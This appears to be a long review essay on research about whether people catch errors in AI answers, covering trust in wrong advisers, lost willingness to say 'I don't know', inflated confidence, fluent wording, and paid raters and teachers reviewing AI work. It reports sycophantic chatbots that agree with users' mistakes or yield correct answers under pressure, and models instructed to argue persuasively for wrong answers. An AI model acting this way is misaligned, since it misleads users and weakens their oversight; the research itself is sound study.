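Shaw and Nave always gave the bonus and the feedback together, so they can't tell which one helped. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback without a bonus. Their participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and then discussed five of them with an LLM for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the LLM to argue for the right answer in each of the first four conversations with some participants, and for the wrong answer in each of them with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

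Participants in one experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation with an adviser. In the fifth conversation, 95% of those whose adviser had always been right adopted its answer, compared with 61% of those whose adviser had always been wrong. A second experiment gave no feedback, and the figures were 90% and 89%. Participants had felt unsure about the fifth question in both experiments, which made them easy to persuade.

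A third experiment, with 420 students, used a question that each participant had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. With feedback, 67% abandoned their correct answer when the adviser had a perfect record, and 21% did when the adviser had always been wrong. Without feedback, 38% abandoned it with the reliable adviser and 48% with the unreliable one, a difference that could be due to chance.

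Participants in the third experiment who got no feedback had some ability to tell when the LLM was wrong, but they did not come to trust it less. In their first four conversations, which were about questions they had felt sure of, they accepted 81% of its arguments for a right answer and 48% of its arguments for a wrong one. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out trusting an AI adviser and lose that trust only when they learn of its mistakes from outside the conversation.

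The LLM in these experiments was allowed to lie and told to be as persuasive as possible, so it was probably harder to resist than a chatbot that makes an honest mistake. But outside the laboratory, people seldom find out the right answer within a minute of asking.

### Saying "I don't know"

A person who doubts an AI's answer and can't find a better one can still decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to do so, in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Such details seldom appear in online text, so language models tend to make them up. All participants could decline to answer, and some could also consult an AI model, Step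 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong.

In the first experiment (Study 1a), people without the AI suspended judgement on 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The live AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment using answers it had given earlier (Study 1b). This time, people suspended judgement on 44% of the questions without the AI and 3% with it.

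In the later experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by saying "I don't know".

| | Suspended, no AI | Suspended, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
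| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When nothing was at stake, the share of right answers fell from about 28% without the AI to 9% with it. If people had consulted the AI only about questions they would otherwise have skipped, they would have got about as many right as people without it. Some people must therefore have given up answers they knew or would have guessed.

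Many participants probably copied whatever the AI wrote. Two of the AI's 18 stored answers, a green turtle and a white uniform, happen to match answers the researchers accepted, so someone who copied every answer would have scored about 11%. Participants who had the AI and no stakes scored between 7% and 11%.

In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question, as AI summaries do in search results. The effect on how often people suspended judgment was about the same as in Study 3, where they had to request the answer. Evidently, an AI's answer discourages people from saying "I don't know" even when they didn't choose to consult it.

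Putting money at stake helped a little. People consulted the AI less often in Studies 2 and 3 (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3, in Study 3), and those who had the AI got more questions right in all three experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would increase suspension (declining to answer) less when the AI was available, but they found no clear sign of this in any of the experiments. Suspension with the AI still never rose above 8%, and people lost money as a result. Under the payment rule in Study 3, declining every question would have lost them nothing, but people without the AI lost an average of about three cents over the six questions, and people with it lost about 36 cents.

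Answering may still have seemed sensible. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%, and people who have found chatbots reliable on other subjects might reasonably have expected better odds. Their mistake would then be overestimating how reliable this AI was on these questions. The experiments do not show whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" responses by as much. With such an AI, answering would often be the better choice.

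The results also do not estimate how much harm AI typically does. Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used a model that would fail, to isolate what people do when an AI gives them a wrong answer. When they put the questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest question, about a character's car, but answered many of the others correctly.

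### Confidence rises whether or not the AI is right

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot reported an average confidence of 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people without it, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, people reported their confidence after each answer, before any feedback. Their confidence averaged 82.2% with the chatbot available and 77.5% without it, and was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

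Confidence rose more on questions that people knew little about. In Marcoccia and colleagues' Study 2, average confidence without stakes was 29.6 out of 100 for people without the AI and 75.9 for people with it, although the AI users got far fewer questions right. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

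When an AI makes people more accurate, they have good reason to be more confident, but they can still overestimate how well they did. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024, later published in *Computers in Human Behavior*) gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and required them to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem. Participants solved 13.0 problems on average but believed they had solved 16.5. An earlier sample of 3,543 people who worked without AI averaged 9.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so participants would have done slightly better by copying its answers.

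The comparison with an earlier sample is a weakness, but a second study of 452 people had its own group working without AI and offered a bonus for accurately estimating one's score. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, reports that people with ChatGPT again both scored higher than people without it and overestimated their scores, despite the bonus.

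Much of this overestimation may come from overrating ChatGPT. Participants in the first study guessed that it would have solved 17.7 problems by itself, about four too many, and they overestimated their own scores by about three and a half. They had already expected to solve 16.0 before they began, so reading its answers can't have created most of the error, although working through 20 problems without feedback didn't correct it. Some of the error probably has nothing to do with AI, because participants also thought they would have solved 11.6 problems alone, about two more than the earlier sample did.

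Fernandes and colleagues found that people who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was 0.21, so technical knowledge accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. People who rated themselves better at appraising AI critically were more confident in their answers, but did not reliably overestimate their scores more. Knowledge of AI did not protect people from overestimating their scores in this study, but the evidence that it misled them is weak.

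Without AI, the people who do worst on such tests tend to overestimate themselves the most, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues report that this effect disappeared among ChatGPT users. The lowest-scoring group still overestimated by about 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7, but a general tendency to overestimate could produce that gap, because people near the top of the scale have less room to guess too high.

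### Why higher confidence means less checking

Thompson and colleagues found that the more right an answer feels, the less time people spend reconsidering it. Suppose someone rechecks every answer they are less than 60% confident in. If an AI makes them more confident in all their answers, fewer will fall below 60%, and wrong answers will go unchecked along with right ones.

The film experiments fit this explanation. In Study 2, AI access raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 and reduced suspension (saying "I don't know") from 17% to 1%. But the AI also supplied an answer, so people may have stopped saying "I don't know" because they felt sure or because they now had something to type. None of these experiments raised confidence without also giving people an answer, so the idea that confidence stops people from checking remains an inference from work on unaided reasoning.

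Rechecking also works only if people are less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. In Fernandes and colleagues' first study, average confidence was 82.5 out of 100 for right answers and 77.0 for wrong ones. People were more confident in one of their right answers than in one of their wrong answers about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Confidence is a weak guide to where the errors are. Suppose someone has 13 right answers and seven wrong ones, and rechecks the five they feel least sure of. If confidence is roughly normally distributed for both right and wrong answers, those five will include about 2.4 of the seven errors on average, compared with 1.75 for five answers picked at random.

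It is less clear that AI makes this ability worse. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of 704 people, compared a group without AI, a group with AI and three groups with added feedback or rewards. On the same measure, people without AI scored 75% and people with AI alone scored 70%. The five groups did not differ significantly on this measure or in how well they predicted their scores on a final test. People in every group tended to underestimate themselves, whereas Fernandes and colleagues found that people overestimated themselves.

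This null result does not rule out a real effect. The final test had only six questions, and the confidence analysis excluded nearly half the participants in those two groups because they got everything right or everything wrong. The remaining data are compatible with both a fall of about 14 points and a rise of about four. The evidence that AI raises confidence is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes people worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

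### Would better models and higher stakes change the results?

The tasks in these experiments are artificial. The CRT's wrong answers are tempting by design, and the film questions ask for details, such as the colour of a turtle, that people cannot work out if they have not seen the film. But the tasks are also very different, since people can check a CRT answer in seconds with simple arithmetic, whereas they can only try to remember a film. A wrong AI lowered accuracy on both, so the effect does not depend on the peculiarities of one kind of question.

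The limits on outside help are a more serious concern. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use any, and Jones and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted doing so. In everyday life, someone who doubts a chatbot can search for a picture of the team's uniform. The experiments measure how well people catch errors with their own knowledge and reasoning, and people who are free to look things up could do better if they take the time to check.

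Participants also had little to lose. In the film experiments, offering a few cents raised the share of right answers among AI users by five to seven percentage points, which suggests that some people had not been trying. Larger sums might do more. Yet AI users with money at stake still got far fewer questions right than people without AI, and Shaw and Nave's paid participants still did worse when the chatbot was wrong. Higher stakes can motivate people to check an answer without giving them the knowledge to recognise an error. These experiments don't show how people behave when their job or health depends on the answer.

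The objection about error rates is the strongest of the three. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time and the film AI was wrong nearly always, while current models are wrong far less often on ordinary questions. If a chatbot were right on 95% of the CRT problems and people used it as they did in the first experiment, they would solve about 69%, compared with 46% alone. Even if they caught none of its errors, the wrong answers would lower their average accuracy by only 2.3 points, while the right ones would raise it by about 24. The errors in these experiments are therefore a poor reason to avoid a good chatbot for someone who cares only about their average score.

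However, a better chatbot would probably make each remaining error harder to catch. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, when an adviser that had been right four times in a row then argued for a wrong answer, participants adopted that answer 96% of the time. This result comes from only 24 people, on questions they felt unsure about. In a fourth experiment, with adults recruited online and the newer model GPT-5, people adopted the adviser's final answer 90% of the time if it had a perfect record and 55% if its record was mixed. A perfect record gave human advisers no clear advantage. Trusting an adviser more after it has been right is sensible, but it leaves people less prepared for errors from a more reliable AI.

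## Do fluent wording and agreement stop people from checking?

People often accept wrong answers from an AI, but the experiments with planted errors don't show why. One possible reason is that the text is polished. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that plausible wording replaces judgement and gives people "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment", a condition they call "epistemia". Their argument is theoretical, and people could miss an AI's errors for at least four other reasons.

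People may accept an AI's wrong answer because it saves them the work of finding their own, or because they stop looking for others once they have one. They may also defer to the AI as they would to an expert, or trust it because it has been right before. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but each predicts that a different change would make people accept fewer wrong answers.

| Explanation | What should make people accept fewer wrong answers |
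|---|---|
| People take fluent wording as a sign of truth | The same answer in clumsier words |
| A ready answer saves effort | Easier checking, or a bigger reward for being right |
| Seeing one answer ends the search for others | A rival answer, or forming one's own answer first |
| People treat the AI as an authority | The same answer from a less respected source |
| People infer reliability from past success | Learning that the AI has been wrong |

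### Hard-to-read type

Psychologists have tested whether making text harder to read makes people think harder. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students the three-problem Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), printed either in clear black type or in small, pale grey italics. Students who read the clear type solved an average of 1.90 problems, and those who read the faint type solved 2.45. At least one mistake was made by 90% of the clear-type group and 35% of the faint-type group. Alter and colleagues reasoned that the faint type had made students less confident, which prompted them to deliberate. The result, which Daniel Kahneman retold in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, suggested that simply changing the type could reduce careless thinking.

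In 2015 Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues pooled the original experiment on faint type with 16 attempts to repeat it. They found that faint type slowed people down slightly but had no effect on how many problems they solved. They also looked for a benefit among people of high cognitive ability, and in particular settings and formats, and found none.

Valerie Thompson and colleagues had already found problems with the idea in 2013, when they compared ease of reading with ease of answering. Answers that came to mind quickly felt more right, as in other studies, but answers to easily read problems did not. People took longer over problems that were hard to read, but the extra time did not lead them to change their answers. In two of the experiments, faint type improved CRT scores among the most able participants, but the larger pool of studies in 2015, in a paper Thompson co-authored,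 did not confirm this.

These results are a good reason not to display a chatbot's answers in hard-to-read type. They are weaker evidence about well-written AI text, because type affects how easily people make out the letters, whereas a chatbot's answer is fluent because of its grammar, order and confident tone. The participants also had to produce an answer themselves, while a chatbot supplies one. If ease of answering matters and ease of reading does not, a chatbot could remove people's doubts even with clumsy prose, because it would still give them an answer at once. But people in Thompson's experiments came up with their quick answers themselves, and an answer that appears on a screen may not feel right in the same way.

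### Does polished AI text seem truer?

Good writing used to take education and editing, so polish was a rough sign that a writer was competent. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that this sign is no longer reliable because LLMs make polished text easy to produce, whether or not it is true. They say readers who still judge writing by its polish fall into the "Fluency Trap".

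In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers read pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, both continuing the same source. They tended to find the AI's passage easier to read, but also to assume that the easier passage was the human one. Among those who got no feedback, the odds of identifying the human passage were about eight times as high when they had found it easier to read. When these people felt most certain, they were right less than half the time. Readers can therefore draw confident but wrong conclusions from how easy a text is to read. However, participants in this study were judging who wrote each passage, not whether it was correct, and GPT-4o had been told that its text did not need to be true.

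*Lost Before Translation* (2026) tested credibility more directly by having participants read scientific texts either in the original or after AIs had passed them to one another about a hundred times. Readers found the transmitted versions more credible, whether the original was cautious or assertive, but what they intended to do did not change by a similar amount. The AIs had also made hedged statements firmer, so readers may have responded to the stronger claims rather than to smoother wording.

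Zhang and colleagues tested the Fluency Trap by asking 81 non-experts to read three short summaries, about the history of silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and rate each from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were fabricated, with inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China, but matched the true ones in length and tone. When the summaries carried no label, people rated the fabrications 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78, a difference that could be due to chance. One participant said the texts "sound believable and well written", and another had judged by how the text flowed.

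Every summary was fluent, however, so the experiment cannot show that fluency caused the mistakes. Someone who knows nothing about early Chinese dynasties would also have trouble spotting an invented one in bad prose. The effect of truth also can't be separated from the effect of topic. Among the unlabeled summaries, the only true one was about quantum computing and the fabricated ones were about silk and matcha, and people may find quantum computing harder to believe.

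In other conditions, a summary came with a "Made with AI" banner or with a sidebar that showed how many of its claims had sources. With the sidebar, the average rating was 8.08 for true text and 3.93 for fabrications, a much wider gap than with the banner (6.70 and 5.04). But the researchers had set the sidebar by hand so that it was always right, and participants only had to read it. When the researchers tried a working version of this score on 200 AI answers, it identified the false ones barely better than chance.

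In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 participants to judge whether 40 claims were true. Participants could ask for advice on each claim and then change their answer. The researchers wrote the advice themselves in eight styles. One stated the key fact directly, another reasoned step by step, and another only asked questions. Others left out a crucial detail, nudged the reader towards the wrong conclusion, or mixed the facts with nonsense, such as a description of the noble gases as generous and high-class.

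Overall, accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it. Confidence rose with every style of advice, even questions, which did not make people more accurate. A question such as "How are Nike and ASICS connected?" gives no verdict for a reader to believe, so fluent answers can't be the only reason people feel surer after consulting an adviser. Some of the rise may come from thinking about the claim for longer, which tends to raise confidence anyway.

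Fluency also doesn't easily explain the effect of the absurd advice, which raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points. People did about as well with it as with the direct statements, though it should have put them off if they judged advice by its polish. They seem to have picked out the facts and ignored the rest. This shows that people can use good information in bad prose, but not whether bad prose would have helped them reject an error.

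Comparisons between the styles are unreliable. Each style came with its own five claims, so some styles may have had easier claims than others. Because 26 of the 40 claims were false, a style that only made people more suspicious would have raised their accuracy. Participants also learned after each claim whether they had been right, so they could work out which advisers to trust. Sabouri and colleagues call the study exploratory, and they name the step-by-step style as the most helpful in one place and the direct statements in another. The questions added about 18 seconds per claim compared with the direct statements, without improving accuracy, which resembles the research on faint type.

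The speed at which text appears can affect how good it seems. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), people imagined that they were writing with AI tools that displayed text at different speeds. They rated the text's quality highest when it appeared at 600 words per minute, slightly faster than most people read. They were not looking for errors, so the study doesn't show whether a slower display would help people find them.

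In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked people to look for faults in answers from several LLMs. Over three rounds, the assessors relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, and they missed well-formed errors. This is consistent with fluent wording discouraging people from checking, but also with people saving effort when checking gets harder. The scoring forms also changed between rounds, which could also have affected the results.

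None of these experiments varied only the polish of the same wrong answer. Mark Steyvers and colleagues varied length and found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at judging which were right. A clean test of polish would give people the same wrong answer in smooth, clumsy and hesitant versions, do the same with a right answer, and compare how often people caught the wrong answer and how often they rejected the right one. If clumsy wording raised both rates, it might only have made people more suspicious in general.

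### Arguments from other people

Users ought to find an AI's explanation easier to judge than their own reasoning, because it comes from outside their heads. Trouche and colleagues found that people often reject their own arguments when they think a stranger wrote them. The participants were more likely to do this when the argument was invalid, so they had become better at telling good arguments from bad ones, not just more negative.

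However, the experimenters had also led participants to believe they had originally given a different answer. The argument therefore seemed to come from someone who disagreed with them, which gave them an obvious reason to look for flaws. The experiment does not show how strictly people judge an argument from a stranger who agrees with them.

A chatbot that goes along with a user's mistake repeats the user's own reasoning, often in better prose, and the user may take this for a second opinion.

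### When the AI agrees with a mistake

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. If people notice their errors partly because another answer conflicts with their own, a sycophantic AI removes one reason to reconsider.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured how sycophantic GPT-5.4-mini is without special instructions. On three sets of two-choice questions, it agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time. In another test, a user repeatedly pressed for a different answer to factual questions. The model ended up right on 60% of them, compared with 82% when instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, so it evidently had the knowledge to answer many of the questions it got wrong under pressure.

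An AI can mislead people by agreeing with them even if it never says anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence. Let h be a possible rule, d0 the evidence that a person starts with and d1 an example that the AI supplies. The person's new belief in the rule is

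p(h | d0, d1) ∝ p(d1 | h) · p(h | d0)

Suppose someone sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to guess the rule behind them. They think there is an 80% chance that the numbers must rise by two and a 20% chance that any even numbers will do. The AI offers 8-10-12 because it fits the first rule. Both rules allow this example, but it is less likely under the second because many more sequences fit that rule. If 8-10-12 is ten times as likely under the first rule, the odds in favor of that rule rise from 4:1 to 40:1, and the person becomes about 98% sure that the numbers must rise by two. A random set of even numbers, such as 14-4-30, would have ruled out the first rule.

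This person reasons correctly but falsely assumes that the AI did not choose the example to suit their guess. Batista and Griffiths prove that if people pick guesses in proportion to how likely each one seems, and the AI confirms whichever they pick, the average belief in each rule does not change. Individuals become surer of their own guesses, but the group as a whole gets no closer to the truth.

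They then tested the idea on 557 people, who saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated how likely their guess was to be right. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. GPT-5.1 gave them another example in each of two further rounds.

| How the AI chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
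| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The effect on confidence is clear, but the effect on finding the rule is less certain. Batista and Griffiths predicted that more people would find the rule with contradicting examples than with confirming ones, but the difference they found could be due to chance. The fivefold gap between random examples and the ordinary chatbot is much larger, though they had not planned that comparison. Contradicting examples may have helped less than random ones because they ruled out too little. A sequence such as 2-8-14 refutes "rises by two" but still fits "rises in equal steps", so a person could move from one wrong guess to the next.

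A fifth group used a chatbot that was instructed to praise people and make them feel intelligent, but had no instructions about which examples to choose. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, which is no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. The choice of examples therefore seems to have mattered more than the flattery.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, reached a similar conclusion about politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain. They traced this to the one-sided facts the chatbots presented. Validation instead explained why people enjoyed the conversations, a finding also reported in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

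A chatbot that agrees with people's mistakes can badly hurt their performance on practical tasks. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, had 24 students repair two faulty machine-learning models, one with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that corrected them. Students closed 49% of the gap between the faulty model's score and the best achievable score with the correcting chatbot, but only 5% with the agreeable one. They started with similar misconceptions in both cases and relied on both chatbots about equally often, but they spent 47% of their time following unhelpful advice from the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% for the other.

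Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable. They either saw no difference or described an unrelated one, such as formatting. Some students blamed their own questions for the poor advice. Having the chatbot contradict them did not always help either. One student dismissed a correct warning and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because of it.

The gap in this experiment may not be the same size with ordinary chatbots. Another model, which had the solutions, first identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots, so the correcting chatbot was better informed than an ordinary one would be. It also contradicted students and gave them correct information together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The researchers also encouraged students to state their guesses, which gave the agreeable chatbot claims to agree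 with.

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) reports an experiment in which sixty people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final one. GPT-4o was not instructed to agree with them. For every four additional wrong items a person had chosen, the AI's advice contained about one more. People whose errors the AI repeated also submitted worse final rankings. This is only a correlation, and GPT-4o might make the same mistakes as a person even without seeing their list, because some items are easy to misjudge. After some participants learned to keep their assumptions out of their prompts and to ask for criticism, the AI was less likely to give wrong items the same rank as they had, but it repeated as many wrong items overall.

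People also become surer of themselves in disputes that have no verifiable right answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 2,405 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. A single conversation with a sycophantic AI left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues report that these effects persisted after they accounted for the response's style and whether people believed it came from an AI or a person. One possible reason, given in an earlier preprint of the work, is that the sycophantic responses mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

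Not every experiment finds such effects. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, and the version they used made no clear difference to this or to the average change in their confidence. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the version that put accuracy first and in 3.6% with the ordinary one, but the overall test for such differences was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. People also rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying.

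The results are mixed partly because researchers mean different things by sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that some study agreement with false claims, while others study support for a user's politics or side in a quarrel. It also says that agreeing and challenging may each have their own effects, so its experiments include a neutral chatbot. In Naveed and Fain's study, the ordinary chatbot was already quite agreeable, so making it more agreeable may have had little further effect.

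### Telling the explanations apart

Past success is the explanation with the most direct support, because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned people to advisers with good or bad records. The record made a clear difference only for people who learned how their adviser had done. Past success therefore doesn't explain why people who got no feedback still often accepted arguments for a wrong answer.

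The effort explanation also has good experimental support, since people accepted fewer wrong exits from a large maze when a highlighted route made checking easy. People in the maze experiments accepted wrong exits even when the AI gave no explanation, just as pilots once shut down an engine in response to a false alert. People can therefore miss a machine's errors without fluent prose, although fluent prose might make them miss more.

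It is harder to tell whether people stop searching because they have seen an answer or because they want to save effort. Marcoccia and colleagues found that even unasked-for answers made people much less likely to say "I don't know", which fits both explanations. If people kept overlooking alternatives when they had good reason to look for them, that would favor the first explanation, but the rewards in the film experiments were too small to test this well. Neither explanation covers the problem of sycophancy. In Batista and Griffiths' analysis, a person can weigh every example carefully and still reach a wrong conclusion, because the AI has left out the examples that would have contradicted their belief.

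The evidence does not show that people generally defer to AI as an authority. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Altay and Gilardi (2024) in which people judged news headlines less accurate when a label attributed them to AI, even when the headlines were true. Some people may still defer, since those who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow Shaw and Nave's chatbot when it was wrong.

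Fluent wording is a plausible reason people miss errors, but it has not been tested directly. If it does mislead people, making the text less fluent will help only if they then find the error. The readers of faint type slowed down but did not solve more problems.

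## Do professionals and paid reviewers catch errors in AI work?

Schools, hospitals and software companies now ask people to check AI output before anyone acts on it. These reviewers have some advantages over volunteers who solve puzzles with a chatbot, because checking is part of their job and many know the subject well. AI companies also pay people to rate their models' behaviour and use those ratings in training, so an error that raters approve can shape the next model.

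### Paid raters judging AI behaviour

In an October 2026 study, Shi and colleagues put 3,957 questions to 416 people from Prolific, an online marketplace for paid research tasks, and collected 35,613 judgements. For some questions, participants judged whether a chatbot had deceived its user, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously. Other questions tested reasoning, facts or knowledge of different cultures. The researchers chose material on which AI models often fail, so the models were wrong about a third of the time.

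Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. For others, Gemini 3 Flash split each question into subtasks, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Three people answered each question in each setup, and the figures below are based on their majority answer.

| | Overall accuracy | Right when the model was wrong (catch rate) | Wrong when the model was right (false overrule rate) |
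|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 24% |
| With three candidates from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 16% |
| Alone, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 22% |
| With subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 11% |

Neither kind of help changed raters' overall accuracy much, but raters with either kind caught the model's errors about two-fifths less often than raters who worked alone and never saw its answer. The raters who had help therefore seem to have relied on it too much.

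Someone who cares only about the number of right answers might still prefer the subtasks, because raters who used them were slightly more accurate than Gemini alone (about 63.4%). The case for subtasks is weaker if some errors are dangerous. When a detailed plan for a household robot was unsafe, raters working alone recognised this 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for raters with candidate answers and 84.9% for raters with subtasks. Both kinds of help made raters more accurate about safe plans.

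Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran each arrangement as a separate study on Prolific, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. They also compared raters' answers with those the models gave when working alone, sometimes with a web search that the assisting models did not have. The advice raters saw may therefore have differed from the answers used in the comparison.

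The researchers at first included older responses from people working alone, but removed them after finding that they skewed the comparison. The older responses gave one set of questions about seven responses each instead of three. A majority of seven is more accurate than a majority of three, so people without help looked more accurate than they were. When the researchers score each rater separately and weight all eight datasets equally, the catch rate is also lower with help, by 12.6 percentage points for candidate answers and 10.8 for subtasks. The drop is probably real, since it appears with two models and two kinds of help, but its size is uncertain.

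### Why three candidate answers did not help

The researchers showed the candidate answers in random order and hid how confident the model was in each. Even so, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% of the time on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. Both kinds of question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right half the time.

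The rationales may have revealed which verdict the model preferred. In one conversation, a user asked which statement about eating disorders applied to their demographic group, and the assistant picked one that assumed the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the assistant replied that it had no information. The correct verdict was that this reply was deceptive, and all three raters working alone reached it. Sonnet wrote without hedging that the reply was truthful in its rationale for the wrong verdict, but began its rationale for the right one with "one could argue". Two of the three raters who saw these rationales chose the wrong verdict.

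Raters could also go along with the model despite having doubts. In another example, a trading agent had bought shares after receiving inside tips, and told its manager about them. Three raters working alone correctly judged that its report was not deceptive, but three raters with candidate answers all judged that it was, with confidence of only 50%, 25% and 50%. Shi and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate how help can mislead, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

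Subtasks were meant to direct people's effort to the parts of a question that were hard for the model. But on questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank, so raters mostly reviewed a chain of reasoning that the model had already completed.

The choice of subtasks can also steer people. For one question, raters had to decide which of two replies a user had preferred. In one subtask, they had to judge which reply gave "a more empathetic and detailed validation" of the user's concern, which favoured the reply with generic reassurance. All three raters with subtasks chose that reply, taking between 57 and 347 seconds. Three raters working alone took between 27 and 80 seconds and chose the reply the user had preferred. The raters with subtasks spent the extra time considering the model's questions, none of which led to the right answer.

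On 12.7% of all questions, the raters who worked alone were right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which to believe would therefore have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of methods for making that choice automatically. On average, even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse than using the more accurate of the two sources for every question.

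### An earlier test on uncertain answers

An earlier study from some of the same researchers, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues), found a smaller problem. It used 1,886 questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. The researchers offered help only on 191 questions where the model, GPT-5-mini, had low confidence, and reported results for 122 of them.

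When raters saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong. The 5.3-point rise could be due to chance, but there was no sign of the large fall that Shi and colleagues found. Raters working alone had done badly on these questions, so they had fewer correct judgements that the advice could lead them to change. Advice from an uncertain model may also be less one-sided, though Xu and colleagues did not test that.

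Subtasks helped on questions that divide naturally into parts, raising accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by ten on factual searches. But on the three sets of questions about deception, raters with subtasks got none right. Xu and colleagues think the subtasks focused on what a conversation was about instead of whether the AI was behaving deceptively, which would let a reviewer answer every subtask correctly and still miss the deception.

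### Teachers who correct a wrong mark

Professionals may do better than online raters because they know what good work looks like. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and decided what the mark should be. A list beside the exercise showed which of the five answers were correct. The exercise had either four correct answers, which deserved an 8, or one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had given the mark.

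| | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Mark three points too low | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Mark three points too high | 1.93 | 1.81 |

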